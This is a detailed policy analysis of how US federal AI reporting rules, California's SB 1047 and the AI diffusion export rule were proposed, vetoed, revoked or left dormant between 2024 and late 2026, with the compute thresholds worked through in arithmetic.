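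The AI reports were more vulnerable because only the 2023 order had called for them. To keep them in a final rule, Commerce would have needed a new order or a broad reading of the 2021 order, which covers who customers are and whether they abuse the service, not what models they train.

BIS no longer had any instructions to write the September reporting rule. It still had the legal power to do so, because its authority under the DPA came through a separate 2012 executive order, but the new president did not want the reports.

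### Why neither was final by January 2025

| | Reporting rule | Cloud rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 11 September 2024 | 29 January 2024 |
| Comments closed | 11 October 2024 | 29 April 2024 |
| Days from then to the election on 5 November 2024 | 25 | 190 |
| Days from then to the inauguration on 20 January 2025 | 101 | 266 |

BIS proposed the reporting rule too late to finish it comfortably before the administration changed on 20 January 2025. A final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, so BIS would have had to publish by about 21 December, 71 days after comments closed. In that time it had to consider the comments, revise the text and send it through a White House review, which could take up to 90 days because the rule was classed as significant. After the election on 5 November, officials also knew that the incoming president had promised to repeal the order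 behind the rule.

BIS could have started sooner. It proposed a permanent version of its survey more than seven months after sending the survey out. Because survey answers were already coming in, a regulation may have seemed less urgent than it turned out to be.

Commerce had almost nine months after the comment period to finish the cloud rule, and the project was by then more than three years old, so lack of time does not explain the failure. The unresolved questions about model size, the number of companies and the allies probably slowed it down. BIS was also busy with rules on chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock* lists several that BIS issued between December 2024 and mid-January 2025, including the AI diffusion rule.

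BIS could publish those export controls first and take comments afterwards. It could not do this for the cloud rule, because both presidential orders told Commerce to propose the regulations for public comment. BIS could therefore issue its export restrictions faster than its rules that mainly required reporting.

### Both rules since January 2025

By December 2026, Commerce appears to have published no final rule or withdrawal notice for either proposal, so both are best described as dormant. AGORA, a database of AI laws that Georgetown researchers maintain, has an entry for each. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* lists the reporting rule as not finalised, but its summary relies on a November 2024 copy of the document. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the cloud rule as proposed but not yet enacted,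 and its summary relies on a March 2025 copy.

BIS published few rules of any kind early in the new administration. In June 2025, BIS official Tim Mooney said the agency's leaders had been assessing which rules fitted their priorities, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025). He said there was by then "a lot of regulatory activity going on", but the big question was what to do about the diffusion rule.

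Agencies normally announce planned rules in the Unified Agenda, which the government is supposed to issue twice a year. The first edition of Trump's second term came out in September 2025. Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* highlights one AI measure from it, a plan for sharing American AI technology with trusted foreign partners, which would replace the diffusion rule. According to American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), the next edition did not appear until 3 July 2026.

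The Unified Agenda can show that an agency has lost interest in a rule but has not formally ended it. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* describes "long-term" actions as those on which an agency expects to do nothing for the next 12 months, while "completed" actions include rules it has withdrawn. Moving a proposal to the long-term list or leaving it off the agenda does not withdraw it.

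A later administration could therefore revive either proposed rule. It would probably have to ask for public comments again, because the proposals reflect the models, chips and cloud market of 2024, and a court might not accept a final rule based on evidence that old.

BIS has since addressed part of the cloud problem through guidance. In 2025 it told sellers of advanced chips to look more closely at cloud companies that showed warning signs, according to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. The 2024 draft would instead have required cloud companies to check their own customers.

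In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further with an interim final rule, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

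The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The rule therefore applies above roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,400 A100s.

A cluster at the 2023 order's reporting threshold would have needed about 320,000 of them.

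The new rule has its own identifier, RIN 0694-AK50, and does not revive the 2024 docket. It covers customers from a limited group of countries, whereas the cloud proposal covered all foreigners. It controls the supply of chips but does not require a report on each foreign training run. Data centres will still have to find out who their customers' parent companies are, much as the cloud proposal would have required. BIS put the rule into force on 19 November 2026, the day it was published, and invited comments for 60 days.

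## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the veto

While the Commerce Department was working on its two rules, California's legislature passed a bill that went much further. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 with the backing of the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The bill would have made AI developers publish documents and report to the state, but it would also have regulated how they built and released their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so the disclosure duties failed along with the rest of the bill.

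### Which models the bill covered

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to Newsom covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power, at average cloud prices when training began. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

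The cost condition would have mattered little at first. An A100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4.5 × 10^17 operations an hour, so a run at the threshold takes

10^26 operations ÷ (4.5 × 10^17 operations per hour) ≈ 2.2 × 10^8 chip-hours.

Training a model with 10^26 operations costs $100 million if a chip rents for about 45 cents an hour. At any higher price, a model above SB 1047's compute threshold also exceeded its cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have started to exempt models that used more than 10^26 operations.

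From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, would have updated the compute thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation, so it could not have extended the bill to models that were cheap to train.

### What companies had to disclose

| Document | Who would get it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | The public, with redactions; the state Attorney General in full on request | Before training began, with major changes published within 30 days |
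| Independent auditor's report | The public, with redactions; the Attorney General in full on request | Every year from 2026 |
| Statement of compliance | The Attorney General | Within 30 days of first release or use, then every year |
| Safety incident report | The Attorney General | Within 72 hours |
| Compute providers' customer records | The Attorney General, on request | Kept for seven years |

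The protocol was a safety framework, and the bill specified some of its contents. It would have required developers to state their rules precisely enough for an outsider to check whether they were following them, and to describe how they would test for dangerous abilities and when they would shut a model down. Developers could have redacted only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

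The bill required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign the statement of compliance. The statement had to include an assessment of the "critical harms" the model might cause and how likely the protocol was to fail to prevent them. The bill explicitly exempted protocols and audit reports held by the Attorney General from California's public records law, but not these statements, so journalists might have been able to obtain them unless another exemption applied.

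Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. A developer would have had to report an incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request, if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

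The bill's duties on compute providers would have applied to clusters that met the 2023 order's thresholds. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the provider would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The bill covered American customers as well as foreign ones, while the federal cloud proposal covered only foreign customers. But providers would only have had to keep records and hand them over if the Attorney General asked.

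The bill would also have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, though not to publish the records. It would have protected employees from retaliation for telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a dangerous model, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover.

### Reasonable care, shutdown and liability

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect the model against hackers and be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. Developers would not have needed the state's permission, as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey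 Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig stressed in a letter of support (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024).

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders.

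A developer that simply failed to publish its protocol therefore risked a court order but not the large fine. A compute provider that failed to keep customer records could owe up to $50,000 for a first violation, even if nobody was harmed.

### The amendments of summer 2024

Legislators amended the bill ten times (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). In June they widened its protection for whistleblowers on the recommendation of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. LAist links that change to a letter from workers at OpenAI and Google and to reports about how OpenAI treated departing staff. The committee quoted the workers' complaint that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks.

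The largest changes came in August. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had told the Assembly that it would support the bill only if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted companies to publish safety protocols, but it did not want the state to prescribe the contents or punish companies over them before any harm had occurred. The main requests compare with the final text as follows:

| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
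|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Yes, but some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board |
| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the regulator | Yes, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Before harm occurs, enforce only publication, honesty and action against imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: large fines required harm or an imminent threat, but court orders did not |
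| Count the quality of a protocol in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Drop customer checks by compute providers | No |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | No, it stayed at 72 hours |

Companies other than Anthropic also sought changes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had also attacked the perjury clause, and Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund credited both start-ups and larger companies with getting the pricing rule removed. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* also describes a change in the standard of care. Developers now only had to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already used, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

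The earlier text would have required developers to send complete protocols and audit reports confidentially to the Frontier Model Division. The final text instead required them to publish redacted copies, and officials would have had to ask for the full versions. The amendments weakened the bill in most respects but would have given the public more information.

The Senate passed an early version of the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly vote was six short of that.

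### Who supported and opposed it

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It praised the duty to publish a protocol and be honest about it as a major improvement "with very little downside". It still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that auditors might enforce vague standards.

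OpenAI opposed the bill the same day. OpenAI (2024) argued that Washington should regulate the most advanced models because they affected national security, and cited the 2023 order, which was revoked five months later, as a sign of federal progress. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state bodies enforcing protocols on weapons risks but did not argue against the protocols themselves.

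Google and Meta sent Wiener letters raising concerns, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Meta objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to duties it considered unrealistic for open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about whistleblowers.

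Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that work on open-source software or AI, shared the worry about open models. The worry had some basis even in the final text, which still required a developer that published its weights to take reasonable care over copies that others modified. However, the developer was liable only for harms that its own model had caused or materially enabled.

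Andreessen Horowitz wrote on 2 August, before the main amendments, that the bill would burden start-ups, expose them to new lawsuits and drive them out of California. It argued that the cost threshold would not protect start-ups because many had raised more than $100 million. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one training run.

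Its criticism of the compliance statements was better. It predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, and that officials would then learn little from the statements. The amendments removed the strongest reason to do this, the threat of perjury, but a company worried about lawsuits would still have had some reason to do it.

Several Democrats in Congress opposed their own party's bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that the science of AI safety was too immature for such requirements. She also feared that liability would stop companies from releasing open models, and that nobody would build a product on a model its developer could switch off. Eight California Democrats in the House then wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, and former Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed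 it. After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still urged the Assembly to reject the bill, but they called public reporting "a positive change" and supported the whistleblower protections.

AI researchers were divided over the bill. Bengio and Hinton supported it, while Fortune (2024) lists Andrew Ng, Stanford's Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the bill's critics.

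Senator Scott Wiener's office also wrote in a press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, that polls had "repeatedly" shown overwhelming support from both parties. The claim is hard to assess because the office did not name the pollsters or the groups that commissioned the polls, and gave no percentages for support. The only survey figures in the release are about AI researchers' general concerns, not the bill.

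### Newsom's objections

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that the state should leave the matter to Washington. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose its targets and how it regulated them.

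Newsom first objected that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. He had a point about biological models, because SB 1047 had no equivalent of the 2023 order's lower threshold for them. The Government Operations Agency could not have closed that gap because of the bill's $100 million minimum. But this was a reason to add a category of small models, not to leave the large ones alone. The minimum was also meant to spare the start-ups whose ability to innovate Newsom wanted to protect.

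Newsom thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it left out smaller models. He offered no evidence that it would. Developers would have had to tell the state in their compliance statements where their precautions might fail, and published audits would have shown at least some failures to comply. SB 53, the narrower disclosure law he signed a year later, also relies on a compute threshold, so he evidently came to accept that risk.

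Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, whether or not the system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. This is a good argument about software for hiring or lending, where the danger depends on the use, but it works less well for the harms covered by SB 1047. Someone could ask an ordinary chatbot for help with a biological weapon, and a thief could put stolen weights to any use. The bill also placed duties only on a model's developer and on large compute providers, so a business that used a large model to summarise its emails would have had none.

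Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing and to risk studies by California's agencies. The evidence in 2024 was thin. Lofgren had made the same point, and even Anthropic wrote that most systems could not yet cause catastrophes, although it expected serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. But the bill allowed for new evidence. It required developers to consider the institute's guidance and California's audit rules to be consistent with it.

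The lack of evidence is a better argument against fixed safety standards than against disclosure, because test results and incident reports are evidence. Newsom would have had more of the evidence he asked for if he had signed a bill with only the reporting duties.

Senator Scott Wiener's office published the supporters' replies in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Wiener accused Newsom of arguing both that the bill went too far and that it did not go far enough, and of not raising these points while legislators could still act on them. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement shows that experts took the danger seriously, but it does not provide the measurements Newsom wanted.

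All three sponsoring groups criticized the veto. Calvin called it a gamble with public safety, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice warned of attacks on the power grid and the financial system. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of wealthy technology companies. Those companies had lobbied hard, but the veto message does not show how much they swayed Newsom.

### Whether Newsom rejected transparency

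Newsom's objections to the thresholds and the evidence applied to the whole bill, including its disclosure duties, but none of his arguments was specifically about publishing protocols, reporting incidents or keeping customer records. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

Lobbying against the bill likewise focused mainly on liability, the shutdown requirement, the effect on open models and the idea of a state regulating national security risks. Critics' objections to disclosure were mostly about details. Anthropic wanted more time to report incidents and no customer checks. Andreessen Horowitz feared that competitors could get confidential documents through public records requests, a problem the final text largely fixed.

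Some supporters thought the bill was mostly about disclosure. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a blog post, thezvi summed up most of the bill's demands as having a policy, telling people what it was and following it. This summary leaves out the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the provision most likely to stop a company from doing what it wanted.

A California governor can strike single items from a spending bill but must accept or reject other bills whole, so Newsom could not have kept SB 1047's disclosure duties and vetoed the rest. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom turned instead to a working group of experts, and Wiener put its disclosure recommendations into SB 53 the following year. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted the bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

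## January 2025: the executive order is revoked

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than four months after Newsom's veto. This ended the federal reporting duty.

Trump had promised to revoke the order for more than a year. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, about a month after Biden signed it, Trump said he would cancel it on his first day in office and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, saying it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Neither promise mentioned the requirement to report on training runs. That requirement bothered House Republicans and libertarian groups more, because Biden had used the Defense Production Act to impose it.

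### Two orders in three days

Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148. He later sent the new order to Congress with a letter, printed as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). According to a follow-up order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, he revoked 78 Biden orders and memoranda that day. The AI order is item (ggg) in Executive Order 14148, between an order on Covid vaccination and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The entry gives only the AI order's number, date and title.

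Trump justified the list as a whole by writing that the Biden administration had embedded "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in every federal agency. His examples were diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy.

Trump gave his reasons concerning AI on 23 January in Executive Order 14179 (reproduced in full on the website CustomsMobile). He wrote that certain policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not identify the barriers, and he mentioned neither the DPA nor the reporting duty.

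The operative sections of this second order only set up a review, although Trump wrote in its introduction that it "revokes certain existing AI policies". His advisers on science, AI and national security had to examine everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify any actions that might hinder American "dominance" in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. Where that would take time, they had to grant companies every available exemption.

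The exemption clause suggests that the quarterly reports might have stopped even if BIS had finalized the reporting rule in 2024. While it was repealing the rule, BIS could have used any exemptions in it to excuse companies from reporting, or declined to enforce it.

### What ended and what survived

The revocation cancelled Biden's instruction to Commerce to collect reports on large models and computing clusters. BIS had sent only a one-time survey and never finalized its quarterly reporting rule, so no regulation required companies to report again. The interim thresholds also lost their legal effect, but later state bills included compute thresholds that CSIS traces to the 2023 order.

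Measures with another legal basis survived. In a 17 March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, Trump wrote that the national emergency over cyberattacks, which was part of the legal basis for the unfinished cloud rule, remained in effect. The AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also continued after the institute became CAISI, because they were voluntary and did not depend on the DPA.

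Trump also kept a version of Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI. He gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and it issued replacements in April 2025. Congress had called for such guidance in a 2020 law, so the office could not simply drop it, but no statute specifically called for reports from AI developers.

The January list of revoked orders did not include one Biden order on AI, which he had signed on 14 January 2025 to speed up the building of AI data centres. Trump revoked it in July with his own order on the same subject.

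### What happened to the reports already submitted

Trump did not tell BIS in either January order to destroy, return or publish the information that companies had submitted, and officials do not appear to have explained publicly what happened to it. BIS probably still has it. The promise of confidentiality came from section 705 of the DPA, so it did not end when the 2023 order was revoked.

BIS normally uses its industry surveys to draw wider conclusions. In November 2026 it began a section 705 survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what was limiting 3D printing for the military. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), officials will keep individual answers confidential but use the combined results to write a strategy for approving printed parts faster.

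BIS does not appear to have published combined results from the AI survey. It expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, which would have made it harder to publish totals without exposing a company's secrets. A total for planned computing power, for example, might have revealed a lot about the largest developer. But BIS could at least have published the number of companies that answered.

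### Whether a president could restore the duty

A president could require the reports again by signing a new order, as long as section 705 was in force. BIS might not even need a new order, because it still has the survey authority it received in 2012, and Trump stated in both January orders that they did not impair agencies' legal powers. BIS sent out its survey 88 days after Biden signed the 2023 order, and it could probably do so faster a second time by reusing the questions.

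Regular reports would take longer if BIS again required them through a rule with a comment period. An administration in a hurry might try an interim final rule instead. The Department of the Interior published one in December 2026, *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), under another part of the DPA, which lets the government put certain energy contracts ahead of others. But Interior mostly copied regulations that the Energy Department had used for years. A rule on AI reports would be new, so companies would have a stronger argument that BIS should have asked for comments first.

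Any such order or rule would also depend on Congress, because most of the DPA expires unless lawmakers renew it. The law firm Haynes Boone's alert *Defense Production Act Lapse* notes that most of the government's powers under the Act expired on 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the US Code that do not expire: 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565. The power to collect information, in section 705 of the Act, is section 4555 of the Code and is not on that list, so it lapsed.

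The lapse lasted about six weeks. It ended on 12 November 2025, when Trump signed a law that also funded the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) records. Congress has extended the Act twice since then:

| Signed | Law | New expiry date of the DPA |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Temporary funding law | 30 January 2026 |
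| 18 December 2025 | Annual defence authorization act | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Temporary funding law | Apparently 11 December 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) confirms the extension to September 2026, and the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025) gives the date Trump signed it. The latest expiry date is less certain. Bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes a section extending the DPA, next to sections that extend other programmes to 11 December. Government funding under the same law also ends that day, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026).

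Officials have treated the Act as in force since September. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported in October 2026 that the administration was using it to increase fuel production, and BIS started its 3D-printing survey the following month. In early December 2026 the government could therefore still compel AI developers to answer a survey, but that power would probably expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

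The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending House bill that would give the Act a longer extension, until September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The bill would let the president put government contracts ahead of others only in declared emergencies. It would also widen the definition of national defence to emphasise public health events, which could make it easier to justify asking AI companies whether their models help people make biological weapons.

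Congress will probably keep renewing the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. It also lists an earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991. A gap that long would have interrupted three or four rounds of quarterly reports.

### Whether Trump was right to revoke it

The argument that reporting was a burden is weak. Critics had not produced a higher estimate than BIS's 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined, and Trump did not name any model that the reporting requirement had delayed. The best version of the argument is that BIS could have kept adding questions and a later administration could have used the answers to justify stricter rules.

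Critics had better grounds for doubting Biden's authority, at least his authority to require companies to report test results. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. The duty to report red-team results fits that complaint fairly well.

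However, Trump has himself invoked the Act for minerals, natural gas and other energy projects, and his officials are using section 705 to question 500 manufacturers. Doubts about the Act therefore do not explain why his administration gave up the AI reports. It could have dropped the questions about test results and kept the more defensible ones about training plans and computing clusters.

Critics were also right that Congress had never voted to make AI developers report their training runs. Biden had based a permanent duty on a general power to conduct surveys, so his successor could end it as easily as Biden had created it. But this is a reason to ask Congress for a reporting law. In Executive Order 14179, Trump asked his advisers for an action plan on AI but did not tell them to seek such a law.

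Supporters of the reporting duty could answer that the government had given up its only compulsory source of information on large training runs while saving a handful of rich companies very little. The information BIS had collected by then gives this argument only modest support, because officials never pointed to a decision that it had changed. The government may have lost little of immediate use in January 2025, but it lost more in the following years because the duty ended just as the first models above the threshold began to appear.

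Trump's officials also later wanted more information about advanced models. The action plan, published in July 2025, criticized "onerous regulation" but called for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme. The 2023 order would have required Anthropic to report any model above the threshold during training, along with the results of any tests of its hacking abilities.

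## January 2025 to 2026: the AI diffusion rule is withdrawn

A week before Trump revoked the 2023 order, BIS issued a much larger AI rule under its export control powers. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later (90 FR 4544). It was an interim final rule, so it was already in force when Trump took office, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

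The rule mainly restricted who could buy American AI chips, but to apply it, BIS would have had to collect a great deal of information about where the chips went.

### Chips, countries and model weights

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains, but BIS made exceptions that depended on the buyer's country. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, France and the United Kingdom, were largely exempt. About 120 other countries could buy chips up to a cap, and adversaries such as China and Russia could not buy them at all. The exception for allies also depended on where the buyer was headquartered, so the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company could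 not use it.

BIS also controlled the export of model weights for the first time, covering unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The control also applied to weights produced abroad on American chips, including fine-tuned versions. A French company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips in France would have needed US permission to send the weights to another country, unless an exception applied.

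BIS justified the rule by citing assessments by US intelligence and homeland security officials that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. BIS also wanted trusted foreign users to benefit from AI, provided they kept the chips and weights secure. It delayed compliance for 120 days so that companies could study and comment on the rule, and gave them until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements.

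### What BIS would have learned

In the amendments themselves, BIS (2025) created or revised several duties to supply information or keep records. The main ones, together with ordinary licence applications, were:

| Duty | Who had to do it | Contents | Whether BIS would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Exporter | The buyer, the chips and their intended use | Yes |
| Notice at least 25 days before sending certain less restricted chips to arms-embargoed countries or companies based there | Exporter | The chips' specifications, the buyer's recent approvals and details of any computing cluster | Yes |
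| One-time certificate for a buyer in an allied country | Buyer, through the exporter | Promises about resale and about renting out the chips | Only for very large buyers |
| Notice with each shipment to an allied buyer | Exporter | A statement that the shipment used the exception for allies | No, it went to the buyer |
| Accounts of chips entering and leaving a factory or warehouse, updated at least every six months | Exporter | The number of chips, for each site | No, unless BIS asked for them |
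| Application and later reports for "validated" data centres | Data-centre operator | Customers, security and chips | Yes |

The notices on exports to arms-embargoed countries contained the most direct questions about clusters. An exporter had to state how much computing power the finished cluster would have, and whether its owner would be the only user or would let others use it too, for example through a cloud service. But the most powerful data-centre chips were not eligible for this procedure, so the questions applied mostly to weaker hardware.

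Exporters had to send an allied buyer's certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined "total processing performance" of 253 million. An A100 scores 4,992 on that measure, so the threshold was roughly

253,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 50,700 A100s.

That is about a sixth of the 2023 order's threshold for clusters. At 40 percent utilization, this many chips would take around six months to perform 10^26 operations, so the certificates would have drawn attention to most foreign buyers who could train a model of that size in a reasonable time.

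BIS would not have learned much about those buyers from the certificates, though. The standard wording contained the buyer's name, a general description of the chips, a signature and several promises, such as not to rent the chips to outsiders for training controlled models. It did not include the data centre's address, the number of chips or the names of customers. Because the certificate was needed only once, BIS would not have learned from it whether a buyer later doubled its order.

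Under another exception, for smaller orders, an exporter could send a single buyer, without a license, chips with a combined score of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year, or about 5,400 A100s. That many chips would need almost five years to perform 10^26 operations. But a smuggler could have got around the limit by setting up several companies and ordering chips for each.

Data-centre operators that wanted many more chips could apply to become "validated end users". BIS would vet them once, and they could then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to tell BIS about their customers and security, and accept inspections. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives 15 January 2026 as the start date for their baseline security obligations.

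This programme would probably have given BIS its best information on where large clusters were. A company with the broadest form of approval had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. BIS could have checked those percentages only if the company disclosed how much computing power it had in each country. For the largest American cloud companies, that would have included their clusters in the United States.

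The rule also covered part of what the unfinished cloud proposal was meant to address. BIS warned cloud companies that if they helped a customer from outside the allied group train a controlled model, they should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If so, the company was supposed to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS would have learned of the training run only if someone applied, whereas the cloud proposal would have required a report on every such run.

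Even with full compliance, the diffusion rule could not have replaced the 2023 order's reports. An American developer that trained its models in the United States, kept the weights there and did not want to become a validated end user would not have had to report anything to BIS. The rule also did not require companies to report what their models could do or how they had tested them. BIS would have gained a record of foreign buyers and, through the validated operators, a fairly good idea of who controlled large clusters abroad.

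### Objections to the rule and arguments for it

On the day BIS announced the rule, Nvidia, which sells most of the chips concerned, called it misguided, complained that officials had drafted it in secret, and predicted that it would slow innovation worldwide without making the United States safer. Oracle, a cloud company with data centres in many of the capped countries, had already warned that the rule would hand foreign markets to Chinese competitors.

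The complaint about secrecy was fair, because BIS asked for public comments only after the rule took effect. The delay before compliance was required partly made up for this. By mid-May, the docket held 67 comments (BIS, 2025).

The prediction about Chinese competitors is harder to judge. Buyers in the capped countries would have had reason to look for other suppliers, but they could have switched only as fast as Chinese companies could make enough good chips. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, repeats the industry's argument and claims that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States, but he gives no example.

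Allied governments objected mostly to the country groups. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were exempt, so Poland and others faced caps within a single market. The European Commission said it was in America's interest for the whole EU to buy advanced chips without limits. The objection was strong because a computing cluster in Warsaw is not obviously more dangerous than one in Berlin, and companies could have moved data freely between them.

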